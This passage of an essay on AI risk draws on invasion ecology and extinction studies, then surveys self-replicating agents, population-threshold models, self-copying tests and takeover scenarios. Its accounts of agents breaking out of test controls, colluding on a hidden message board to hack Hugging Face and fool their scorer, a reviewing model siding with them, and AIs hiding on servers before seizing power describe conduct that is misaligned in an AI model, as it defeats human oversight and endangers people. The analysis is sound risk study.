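According to IPBES, researchers have documented harm from 22 percent of established alien invertebrate species, 14 percent of vertebrates, 11 percent of microbes and 6 percent of plants. If intelligence were the main source of damage, vertebrates should rank first, but invertebrates do. The comparison is crude because the percentages also depend on what biologists choose to study. For example, people may notice a microbe only once it makes something ill, which would inflate the figure for microbes.

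### Brain size and the victims

Intelligence might also protect an animal from a new threat. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared the skulls of 291 living mammal species with those of 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. The space inside the skull, which closely matches brain size, was on average 83 percent larger in living species than in extinct ones of the same body size.

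Much of that gap reflects the groups the animals belonged to. It shrank to 53 percent after accounting for differences between orders, and to 14 percent after accounting for the species' evolutionary relationships. Even a 14 percent difference may matter, because in one of the models, a brain that much larger at the same body mass is associated with about 46 percent lower odds of extinction.

Body size still mattered more. A model with only body mass and evolutionary relationships explained 81 percent of the variation in which species survived, and adding brain size raised this to 84 percent. Many of the small-brained mammals, such as the giant sloths and the giant marsupials, lived in South America and Australia, where animals had no experience of human hunters. That inexperience may partly explain the link between small brains and extinction. Dembitzer and colleagues left out birds, reptiles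 and the smaller islands, so we can infer little from their result about places like Guam.

*Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* reports the opposite among living species: mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction from farming, building, hunting and climate change. Large-brained animals tend to grow up slowly and breed late, and primates in particular attract hunters and wildlife traders.

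*Predictors of extinction risk in large tropical forest mammals* (Schowanek, Sheil and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. The researchers studied 210 mammal species from 64 tropical forests, including species that had died out over the past 130,000 years. Over that period, small-brained species were more likely to disappear. But when the researchers excluded species that were already extinct worldwide and looked at which of the rest had survived in each region, brain size no longer had a significant effect.

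Studies of living species leave out many of the most vulnerable animals because they are already extinct. If small-brained giants died out first, the remaining mammals differ less in the traits that once determined whether they survived, so the drawbacks of a large brain, such as slow breeding, may become easier to see. This explanation is convincing for mammals, though it means the protection a large brain gives depends on the period and the threat.

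The evidence from birds is inconclusive. Lemoine and colleagues compared 426 birds that died out before 1500 with more than 10,000 others. Large birds, scavengers, flightless birds on islands, and birds from regions that had lost many of their large animals were more likely to die out. They also tested relative brain size, but their summary doesn't link it to extinction. They had brain measurements for only about 4 percent of the extinct species and estimated the rest from close relatives, so they could easily have missed an effect.

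### The brain size of the killer

Few studies test whether extinctions increase as the species that causes them becomes more intelligent. Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, tried to test this for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. Over the past four million years, hominin brains grew from less than 500 cubic centimetres to about 1,500. East Africa lost many of its large carnivores in the same period, including sabre-toothed cats, bears and giant otters.

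In a study of 279 fossil finds from 88 carnivore species, extinction rates among carnivores heavier than about 21 kg rose as hominin brains grew, while rates among smaller carnivores stayed constant. Changes in temperature and rainfall did not fit this pattern. Early hominins might have driven the large carnivores away from their kills, perhaps with nothing more than thorny branches, so they need not have hunted the carnivores or even competed with them as hunters.

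However, the loss of forest fits the extinctions about as well as brain size does, and the two changed so closely together (R² = 0.87) that the fossils can't be used to tell their effects apart. Faurby and colleagues also studied carnivores in present-day Africa, where large species make up a smaller share of carnivores in places where people have more impact on the land. Forest cover had a small effect, and its direction depended on the statistical method. When they applied these modern relationships to past changes in climate and vegetation, the predicted share of large carnivores hardly changed, although the actual share fell steadily.

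Faurby and colleagues' conclusion that only hominins can explain the decline is too strong, because modern farms and roads are a poor guide to the effects of small groups of hominins millions of years ago. Tools also improved as brains grew, and hominin numbers may have changed too. The study is still some of the best evidence that a more intelligent competitor does more damage, but it can't separate the effect of intelligence from that of technology.

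### A wider range of victims and places

Intelligence most clearly increases the variety of species and places that one killer can affect. The wolfsnail depends on other snails for food, and the chytrid fungus has caused declines in many species, all of them amphibians. The large animals that disappeared as people spread around the world included mammals from many families and orders, as well as birds and reptiles. Svenning and colleagues note that these losses occurred in every climate zone. Climate may have contributed to some of them, but no other species has a comparable list of probable victims.

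As in New Zealand, people got this range more from inherited culture than from any advantage in a single hunt. A snake that specialises in climbing trees can be at least as dangerous to a roosting bird as a person is.

Human intelligence has also helped species with little or no intelligence spread. Invasive species are by definition ones that people have moved, so human transport contributed to all the extinctions in the IPBES figure of 60 percent, including that of the Guam flycatcher.

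People can also choose a population to exterminate, which snakes and fungi cannot do. Roy and colleagues report that 88 percent of attempts to eradicate invasive species across 998 islands over the past century succeeded. Most successes involved small or slow-spreading populations, particularly of vertebrates, in isolated places. Eradication over large areas is often infeasible, and most attempts in the sea and in connected waterways have failed. Even when a species plans an extermination, a confined population is much easier to eliminate than a widespread one.

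## AI agents that copy themselves

People can still confine most AI systems, because the systems run on machines whose owners can switch them off. AI agents carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. If they began setting up more agents on other people's machines, confining them would be harder. A few agents could then grow into a large population, as a few founders did with the Nile perch and the frog fungus. The harm they did would depend on how fast they multiplied as well as how clever each one was.

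### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, the April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that led to the exchange with Boudry, examines when AI will become capable of evolving by natural selection. It distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the standard of success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, selection comes from the environment, and whatever spreads best becomes common.

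Both kinds of evolution already happen in computers, as Boudry explains in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, uses a language model to write a changed version, and tests the result on programming problems that humans chose. Tierra is a sealed digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, with no human judging them. It has produced parasites, including some that live on other parasites.

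Müller and his co-authors conclude from their rabies example that evolved AI could be dangerous without superior intelligence. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that physical robots that evolve could do serious harm with only animal-level intelligence, because many weak individuals can cooperate, as ants and wasps do.

Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argue that self-replicating AI threatens human survival through competition. They reason that AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert some that are vital to people. Their conclusion follows only if the AI population keeps growing until it takes electricity, land or water that people can't do without. In the competition equations for Neanderthals and modern humans, two populations whose needs overlap only partly can both survive. People would also be trying to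 switch the replicator off.

### How incomplete control breeds resistance

Müller and his colleagues also warn that any imperfect control over AI reproduction will select for whatever evades it. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way.

Suppose a million copies of a rogue program are running, and each sweep by defenders deletes all but one in a thousand ordinary copies. Ten of the million carry a change that gives them a 50 percent chance of surviving each sweep. The first sweep leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and five changed ones. If both kinds then multiply at the same rate until there are a million again, about 5,000 are changed. The second sweep leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and 2,500 changed ones. After the copies multiply back to a million, the third sweep deletes only 64 percent of them, compared with 99.9 percent in the first.

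This is why the three want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. People have seldom achieved such control over living things. Boudry notes that after centuries of effort, humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

AI developers might also weaken their control over their systems because they select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them. Breeders, by contrast, have mostly selected livestock for traits that do not make the animals harder to handle.

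AI could evolve faster than animals because a system can pass on what it has learned and redesign its successors instead of relying on chance mutations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares these mechanisms in a mathematical model. In the model, inherited learning leads to faster adaptation than natural selection, and deliberate redesign is faster still, provided that the learning is effective enough. According to the paper, faster adaptation can also lead sooner to behaviour that a mistaken objective rewards, without correcting the mistake.

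### Exact copies do not evolve

The rogue program became harder to delete only because ten of the million copies differed from the rest. If all had been identical, each sweep would have worked as well as the last. Hintze (2026) applies this point to AI in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. Copying a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, produces an exact duplicate, so a model that copies itself this way can replicate but not evolve.

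Hintze built very small language models that reproduce by training their offspring from scratch, which introduces errors. In one lineage of three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, and the other 17 had errors that stopped them from reproducing. When Hintze added text that the program never runs, some errors did no harm and passed to later generations. In further experiments, selection improved the models and adapted them to narrow niches.

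Large models can't yet reproduce in this way with a reasonable amount of computing. Training an offspring takes days of computing and transfers only part of the parent's knowledge. Selection also tends to lower mutation rates, and a language model could lower its own rate to zero, which no organism can do, and so stop evolving.

An agent can pass on more than its weights. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that prompts, memories, tools and code can also persist from one agent to the next. They want regulators to check whether a system can create new instances of itself, pass on such material, change it, have some of those changes favored by selection, and act on the outside world. A population of agents with identical weights could meet all five conditions if the agents rewrote their instructions and passed them on.

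### Boudry's case for domestication

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich argue that evolution alone does not make AI selfish, because the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. They call evolution under human control domestication, and say that an AI goes feral when it reproduces without that control. Companies, customers and regulators want obedient and helpful systems, so AI has so far evolved under domestication. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also predicts that humans will at first decide which systems get computing power, and therefore which lineages grow.

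Müller and his co-authors object that when a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it, which looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, even if many people do it. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, and their varied tastes led to variety. Even criminals who modify an AI choose its traits for their own purposes. The distinction between breeding and blind selection is fair, but it offers little reassurance if a criminal wants a program that spreads and resists removal, since blind selection would favour the same traits.

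Boudry also points to chess computers, which became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with a command line can change the machine it runs on.

In a July 2026 commentary in *PNAS*, which had published the original paper, Boudry disputed how close the danger is. In a reply published there the same month, Müller and colleagues said that speculation about timing deserves little confidence and that, with stakes this high, regulators should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Their argument is a good reason to take precautions now that require little money or effort, but it isn't evidence that the danger is near.

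Their reply also argues that breeding can fail even while humans stay in charge. Breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. Statistically, a system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Over a billion uses, that rate would produce about 300,000 failures.

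On timing, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission. They concede that the copying did not result from evolution, but think it could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

The two sides partly agree about self-replicating agents. Boudry thinks some AI will plausibly go feral at some point and would be very hard to stamp out. He thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating agents. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the usual scenarios of AI catastrophe "astronomically implausible," but it also advises against giving agents the power to replicate.

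### Parasites, malware and newcomers

Boudry does not think feral AI would end the world. The essay argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and that predators rarely kill off all their prey. Müller and his colleagues do not address this argument in their reply.

Parasites and hosts that have lived together for a long time are a biased sample, because pairs in which the host died out are no longer there to study. Suppose 1,000 parasites each reach a new host species and 50 of them exterminate it. A biologist who arrives later finds 950 pairs, all coexisting, and could conclude that parasites never exterminate their hosts, even though 5 percent of the new arrivals did.

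The frog fungus devastated frogs on continents it reached recently, but not in Asia, where it has lived for a long time. The native rats of Christmas Island may be another example of harm from a new arrival. A feral AI would also be a newcomer, so we can learn little about it from the long coexistence of mammals and rabies. Boudry is still right that extinction is unusual, since even new arrivals seldom exterminate a native species.

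The comparison also assumes that the AI would depend on people as a parasite depends on its host. But the AI would directly need computers, and a shortage of people would slow it only because people currently keep the computers and power stations running.

Computer viruses are a closer precedent because they also run on computers. Boudry observes that malware and its opponents have been in an arms race for decades without a true catastrophe, and expects obedient AIs to help hunt feral ones. Only a rogue AI that improved too fast for anyone to respond would break this pattern, and Boudry considers such rapid improvement very implausible.

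Unlike older malware, an AI agent can look for new weaknesses and adjust to each machine, so defenders can't rely on recognising one fixed program. But a capable language model needs powerful processors that few machines have, whereas ordinary malware is small and runs almost anywhere. The record of older malware offers some reassurance about AI, but it comes from programs that could not work out new attacks for themselves.

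### How cooperation creates a threshold

Agents could spread without evolving. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of agents that try to add members, either by gaining access to more computing power or by recruiting agents already running. The population loses members when they run out of budget or defenders shut them down, and it grows if additions exceed losses.

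If each agent works alone and time passes in rounds, each long enough for one attempt, the expected change per round is

N × (κ × q − μ)

In each round, each of N agents makes one attempt, which has probability q of succeeding. A success adds κ agents on average, and a share μ of the agents is lost each round. The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ. This condition doesn't depend on N, because doubling the number of agents doubles both the additions and the losses.

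Size matters once the agents cooperate. In this version all N agents work on one joint attempt, and a success adds κ new agents for each existing one. Their chance of success, p(N), rises with their number because they can divide up the work and share what they find:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N / N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the chance of success for a group of N₀ agents that someone has already tested, and β measures how much extra members help. Additions balance losses when p(N) equals μ/κ, which gives a threshold of

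N₀ × ((1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

This is the strong form of the Allee effect, in which a population shrinks if it is below a threshold size and grows if it is above it. The ecologist Warder Allee and a colleague reported in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a tested group of 16 agents succeeds 10 percent of the time, μ/κ is 0.2, and β is 0.035. Doubling the group then lowers its chance of failure by only about 2.4 percent. The threshold is still just 463 agents. If a success doubles the group (κ = 1) and a fifth of the agents are lost in each round, the numbers are:

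| Number of agents | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Expected change per round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 percent | −10 percent |
| 100 | 15.6 percent | −4.4 percent |
| 463 | 20 percent | None |
| 1,000 | 22.1 percent | +2.1 percent |
| 10,000 | 28.2 percent | +8.2 percent |

The agents in the larger groups are no more capable than those in the group of 16. A company that tested 16 agents and saw the population shrink could be wrong to conclude that 10,000 would be safe. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow, but its published results for groups on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16. They want companies to enlarge groups of agents gradually, in controlled conditions, and to re-estimate the threshold for each new model.

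### What the threshold depends on

Crawley and Tanaka chose their numbers to illustrate the idea, and modest changes to them move the threshold a long way.

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| The group of 16 succeeds 15 percent of the time | 90 |
| Defenders and other causes remove 30 percent of agents per round | About 21,000 |
| Extra members help less (β = 0.025) | About 1,780 |
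| Extra members help more (β = 0.069) | 88 |

The last two rows use the lowest and highest values of β that Crawley and Tanaka estimated from one OpenAI model's results on a cybersecurity benchmark. Each estimate uses only three group sizes, and the benchmark did not test whether agents can set up more agents. So nobody yet knows where the threshold lies for real agents, or whether there is one.

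The row on losses is good news for defenders, because when extra members add little, removing a moderately larger share of agents raises the threshold enormously. A population that starts small would also tend to die out on its own, whereas the Nile perch grew steadily from a handful of fish.

The model assumes that agents are lost at a steady rate and that computing power never runs short. But a large population would attract more attention, and suitable machines would become scarce, so growth would slow as it did for the perch. Coordination can also break down. In one variant, a shared bottleneck limits how much work a group can do together, which raises the threshold to about 550 and removes it if the gains from cooperation are too small. In another, agents in large groups interfere with one another, and only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

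The equation also describes averages, which can mislead when a group's growth depends on one joint attempt. Suppose a group of 500 agents has a 20 percent chance of success in each round. Success doubles the group, but whether or not it succeeds, it loses a fifth of the members it started the round with. After one round it has 900 members if it succeeds and 400 if it fails. The average is still 500, but five rounds would typically bring one success and four failures, leaving only about 370 agents. Under these assumptions, a group would need roughly 7,800 members before it would typically grow.

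A population of agents far above the threshold will spread, but the equations don't model how that affects people. The effects of a large number of agents on stolen machines could range from higher electricity bills to a catastrophe, depending on what the agents did.

### Self-copying in tests

Researchers have measured some of the abilities such a population would need. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier results. In a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues, a model copied itself in 70 percent of attempts when the researchers had already given it access to a second machine. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but it saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

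Air and colleagues added the step of breaking into the second machine. The table shows how often each model managed both the break-in and the copying, leaving out runs in which it refused.

| Model | Release | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81 percent |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33 percent |

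The Claude and GPT models installed copies of Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, because their own weights are kept private by their developers. But a small Qwen model did copy itself in 33 percent of its runs. In one demonstration it spread through a chain of three further machines in under three hours, with no human help after the first instruction. Developers have released stronger models since, so current systems would probably succeed more often under the same conditions.

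Those conditions were easy. The researchers told the agents to replicate and told them which machine to attack. Each target had one simple weakness, no added defences, and enough processing power to run the copy. Few servers on the internet have suitable processors, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to spread outside the laboratory is probably finding ones that an agent can break into.

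The tests also counted new copies but not lost ones, since nobody was trying to remove them. If lone agents succeed a third of the time and each success adds one copy, the population grows only while less than a third of it is removed during each round of attempts. Against defended machines, agents would succeed less often and lose more copies.

Researchers disagree about how quickly defenders would notice an AI copying itself. Hintze thinks the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because such models need so much computing power. Air and colleagues are less confident, because large file transfers and heavy computing are routine in the AI industry. They cite a median of ten days for companies to discover an intrusion, while each copy in their tests took less than an hour to make. But early detection matters less if the copies soon run out of machines that can host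 them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 is better evidence about cooperation than about copying. Agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They wanted to fool the program that scored them and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face.

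The agents divided up the work, and some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others. They also quarrelled and disrupted each other's work, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a very long run. This supports Crawley and Tanaka's premise that numbers can add to ability, but it doesn't show how fast ability rises with numbers.

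The incident also supports Müller and his colleagues' warning about breeding. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training reinforced the cheating. Humans controlled that process throughout and selected for high scores, but some of the resulting agents were good at escaping restrictions.

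OpenAI's defences were slow. In early July, its security team rebuilt the system that hosted an earlier message board. This happened to erase the board, but the agents soon set up another. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach a week after it happened.

Boudry's hope that obedient AIs will police rogue ones also looks less justified. Wijk and colleagues could not have analysed all their material in the time available without GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents involved. But they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

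The agents were not a self-sustaining population. The group grew because OpenAI launched more test runs and the new agents found the message board. Activity fell once many of the runs had ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators. The information on the board lasted longer, and later agents could use it after the agents that wrote it had stopped running. This is one of the kinds of inheritance that Rana and Singh want regulators to look for.

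Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the next step is a lasting, hidden group of agents inside an AI company. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote in August that the most advanced agents would probably be capable of this within six months. The company itself would keep supplying such a group with computing power and better models, so the agents would not have to take over strangers' machines one at a time.

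## Large numbers of AIs at about human level

A company that profits from AI agents has good reason to run as many as it can, so agents could become very numerous without secretly copying themselves. The philanthropy executive Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, that a large enough population of AIs could defeat humanity even if none of them was smarter than a person. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

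In the essay, Karnofsky assumes that AIs would want to do this and would cooperate, and asks only whether they could succeed.

### How many copies could run

Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training an AI, which means creating it, takes far more computing than running it afterwards. A developer that has just trained the first human-level AI would therefore have enough hardware to run a huge number of copies. The number that could run for a year is

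T / (c × 31.6 million)

where T is the number of operations (basic arithmetic steps) that training took, c is the number that one copy needs each second, and 31.6 million is the number of seconds in a year. Karnofsky adapts his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, and sets T at 10³⁰ and c at 10¹⁴. The result is about 317 million copies, more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

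| Operations to train the AI | Operations per second to run a copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 million |
| 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 32,000 |

The first row is Karnofsky's estimate, and the second uses the central estimate from Cotra's report of the computation needed to run an AI. The other two rows show that, oddly, the method gives fewer copies for an AI that takes less computation to train, because it counts only the copies that the training hardware can run. But an AI that took only 10²⁶ operations to train might also take less computation to run, and many other companies would own enough hardware to run it.

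Karnofsky treats the first few hundred million copies as a starting point. They could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, which might quickly bring the population into the billions.

A developer could also use the hardware to run fewer copies at a higher speed. At best, the machines that run 317 million copies at human speed could run 3.17 million copies 100 times as fast. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) suggests a much larger gain, because microprocessors operate at least a million times as fast as neurons. All else being equal, an AI might then do 11 days' worth of human thinking every second. On Karnofsky's figures, however, one second of human-level thought takes 10¹⁴ operations, so an AI thinking a million times as fast would need hardware that does 10²⁰ operations per second.

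The estimate is an answer to Grace's point that an AI about as intelligent as one human should have about as much power as one human. Hundreds of millions of such AIs would be more like a large country whose citizens all had the skills of highly paid professionals.

People could still try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well while companies spread them through the economy, and to act only once they had a real chance of winning, as rebels often do. They would also need somewhere safe to run. Human allies might rent property and servers for them, or the AIs might disguise their activity on a company's own servers as ordinary work. From there they could make money, recruit more people and develop weapons.

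### Money, management and cooperation

One reader of the Cold Takes essay objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that a developer might spend 99 percent of its budget on training and have little left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that a developer able to raise a large sum for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked. That is plausible, but at 2021 prices of about a dollar for every 10¹⁷ operations, training alone would cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's yearly economic output. Computing would have to become far cheaper before any company could afford the training.

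The copies would also need useful work, and someone would have to divide the tasks among millions of them and check the results. New drugs and machines need physical trials, factories and official approval, which don't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. These limits are a good reason to doubt that the copies would get rich very quickly, but a weaker reason to think they would be harmless once companies had found work for them.

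Other readers questioned whether the AIs would cooperate. AIs built by different companies for different purposes might have different goals, and conflict among them could give people time to react. Karnofsky replied that the answer was unclear, but that AIs developed by very similar processes might well have more in common with each other than with humans. Another reader expected people to unite against an AI takeover more readily than they do in a civil war, because nearly everyone would lose if AIs took over, but admitted that humanity's record of solving global problems together is far from perfect.

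OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the fluid-flow problem and they solved it, but Karnofsky's estimated population is about 32,000 times as large, so this group was far too small to rival a country. The attack on Hugging Face is more relevant to cooperation, because those agents worked together even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Cooperation between AIs therefore seems a more reasonable assumption than it did in 2022, at least for agents that run on similar models and have similar tasks.

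"Human level" is also a simplification. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that AIs were already better than people at some things, such as playing Go and mastering 200 languages, but lacked other abilities. Like Russell, they doubt that AI will reach human level at a single moment, and they expect the danger to rise steadily as particular abilities improve. AI has since moved further ahead of experts in some fields, including parts of mathematics, but still depends on people for much physical work. A population of AIs that was brilliant at hacking and persuasion might be dangerous long before it matched people at everything, although it would still need people if it couldn't do jobs such as repairing a power station.

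### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Karnofsky's AIs would have the advantage of numbers. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) examines cases in which a few people took over much larger societies whose members were just as intelligent.

- Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000 people. An uprising drove the Spaniards out, but they returned with local allies and captured the city in 1521.
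- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He seized the emperor in an ambush and later ruled through puppets, although the Spanish took until 1572 to secure the whole region.
- Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. By 1513 he had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from opponents with more cannon than he had.

Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. The Europeans had learned from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for over a century, and Pizarro's strategy resembled Cortés's. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over the world with only a modest advantage, perhaps by advising one human faction until the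 AI became the real ruler.

An obvious objection is that Kokotajlo chose three famous successes. He replies that all three conquerors came from one small region at about the same time, and that he had predicted a third case from the first two before he heard of Afonso. This makes pure luck a less likely explanation. But it doesn't show how often small expeditions failed, so the cases are much better evidence that such takeovers are possible than of how likely they are.

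Disease is a more serious complication. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in the Americas because they had never been exposed to it, while many Spaniards were immune. Kokotajlo first responded to this criticism by limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but dropped the limit after reading three history books. He says that smallpox struck the Aztecs only after Cortés had seized the emperor and found allies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. The limit still seems right for Peru, where an epidemic had killed the previous emperor and helped start a civil war before Pizarro arrived.

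Cortés also had a large force. Oxford University Press describes an attacking army that was more than 99 percent non-Spanish. Most were Nahuas, the wider group to which the Aztecs belonged, and many were Aztec subjects. The archaeologist David Carballo, also writing for Oxford University Press, cites the historian Matthew Restall, who considers it a myth that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire. Kokotajlo gives similar numbers and treats the alliances as evidence of Spanish cunning. But the allies had their own reasons to fight, and could reasonably have seen the Spaniards as useful recruits to their own war.

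Historians also disagree about weapons. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists the usual explanations as Spanish firepower, horses, the conquerors' boldness and divisions within the empires. Horses and steel were old technologies in Europe and Asia, but armies in the Americas had never faced them, so the gap may have been larger than Kokotajlo suggests. Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, considers new military methods insignificant to European expansion before the Industrial Revolution. He attributes that expansion to local allies and, above all, to European deference towards powerful states elsewhere. In *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman adds that Europeans came to dominate the sea largely by default, because many rulers cared little about war and trade there. If so, Afonso is a weaker precedent, since he took places that the strongest land powers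 had little interest in defending.

The conquerors also did far better against centralised societies. Hennessy notes that the Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly, while nomadic hunters and people in the jungle stayed unconquered for centuries. Capturing an emperor gave the conquerors power only over people who obeyed him. An AI that gained control of a government might likewise gain a whole country at once, but it would still have little power over people who did not rely on that government.

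These cases are good evidence that a group can take power from a much larger one without being more intelligent. But they are precedents for disempowerment, not extinction. Millions of people died, but the Spanish had a reason to keep the survivors alive because they wanted labour and tribute from them. AIs that could do all the work themselves would not have that reason.

### AI as a competitor for human work

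AIs could also displace people without conquering them. Hendrycks argues that companies and governments will keep the AIs that serve them best, and that this selection will favour selfish behaviour. A company that tells its AI never to break the law gives it fewer options than a rival that tells its AI not to get caught. Boudry would call this breeding, because humans do the choosing. Hendrycks would answer that a company under competitive pressure is not free to choose the safer AI.

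The same pressure applies to the choice between AIs and human workers, and Hendrycks treats automation as a sign that selection favours AIs. Suppose that companies with AI managers start with a tenth of a market and grow 5 percent a year faster than the rest. They overtake their rivals after about 45 years, or 12 years if they grow 20 percent faster. Nobody has to decide that AIs should run most of the economy, because companies that keep human managers lose customers. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this.

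Bengio and colleagues compare AI to an invasive species. They say a predator can't hunt its prey to extinction, because it needs the prey to survive, but an invader can displace a native species if it competes for the same niche and has a large enough advantage. They think AI is more like the invader because developers explicitly design it to do what people do. The brown tree snake is a counterexample to their claim about predators, but their point about competition does not depend on that claim.

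Both papers are about AIs that greatly surpass humans. AIs could compete with people for jobs without being that capable, since an employer may prefer an AI that is slightly worse than a person but much cheaper.

The comparison is weaker in its use of the word "niche." Animals compete for things that keep them alive, whereas people need work mainly for the income. AIs and people could compete for nearly all the same jobs while needing very different things to stay alive or keep running. AIs need electricity, chips, cooling and some land, but no food or clean air, so under the competition equations both would survive unless AIs had a very large advantage.

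A large enough population can still do great harm with a small overlap. Take an invented world whose resources could support 10 billion people, and suppose that each AI uses up one-hundredth of what a person needs:

| Number of AIs | People the remaining resources could support |
|---|---|
| 300 million | 9.997 billion |
| 100 billion | 9 billion |
| 500 billion | 5 billion |
| 1 trillion | None |

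A population of the size Karnofsky estimated would make almost no difference. The danger in this example comes from growth that nobody stops, and it would be the same even if the AIs did no human work.

### From lost wages to lost necessities

People can also die when goods are plentiful if they can't pay for what they need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to this outcome in which AI replaces human labour until people can no longer afford the basics of survival. Much of the remedy it proposes comes late in this path and consists of making sure people's needs are met however the economy changes.

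Losing work need not lead to that outcome. Children, retired people and the owners of large fortunes already live without wages. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, with 60 going to workers, and AI then raises output to 1,000 while wages fall to zero. A 10 percent tax on output would bring in 100 units, more than the 60 that workers lost. But people without jobs might not have enough power to keep such a tax in place.

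Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures might stop serving people if AIs took over the work people do. These institutions serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the institutions depend on human work. About 60 percent of US economic output pays for labour, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who cooperate. If AIs took over those roles, a government could ignore its citizens without going bankrupt or losing its army.

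This could happen without any AI seeking power or suddenly becoming more capable. Each company and government would hand over a little more control to AI because its rivals were doing so. The losses would also reinforce each other, since companies that had grown rich from AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion. As with the Nile perch fishery, many people would come to depend on the change that was harming others.

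Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of this. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is wealthy. AI companies might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or businesses might stop supplying goods that only people need. Only absolute disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, but it is also more speculative, because institutions would have to keep failing while large numbers of people visibly went without food or heating.

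### Ownership, law and comparative advantage

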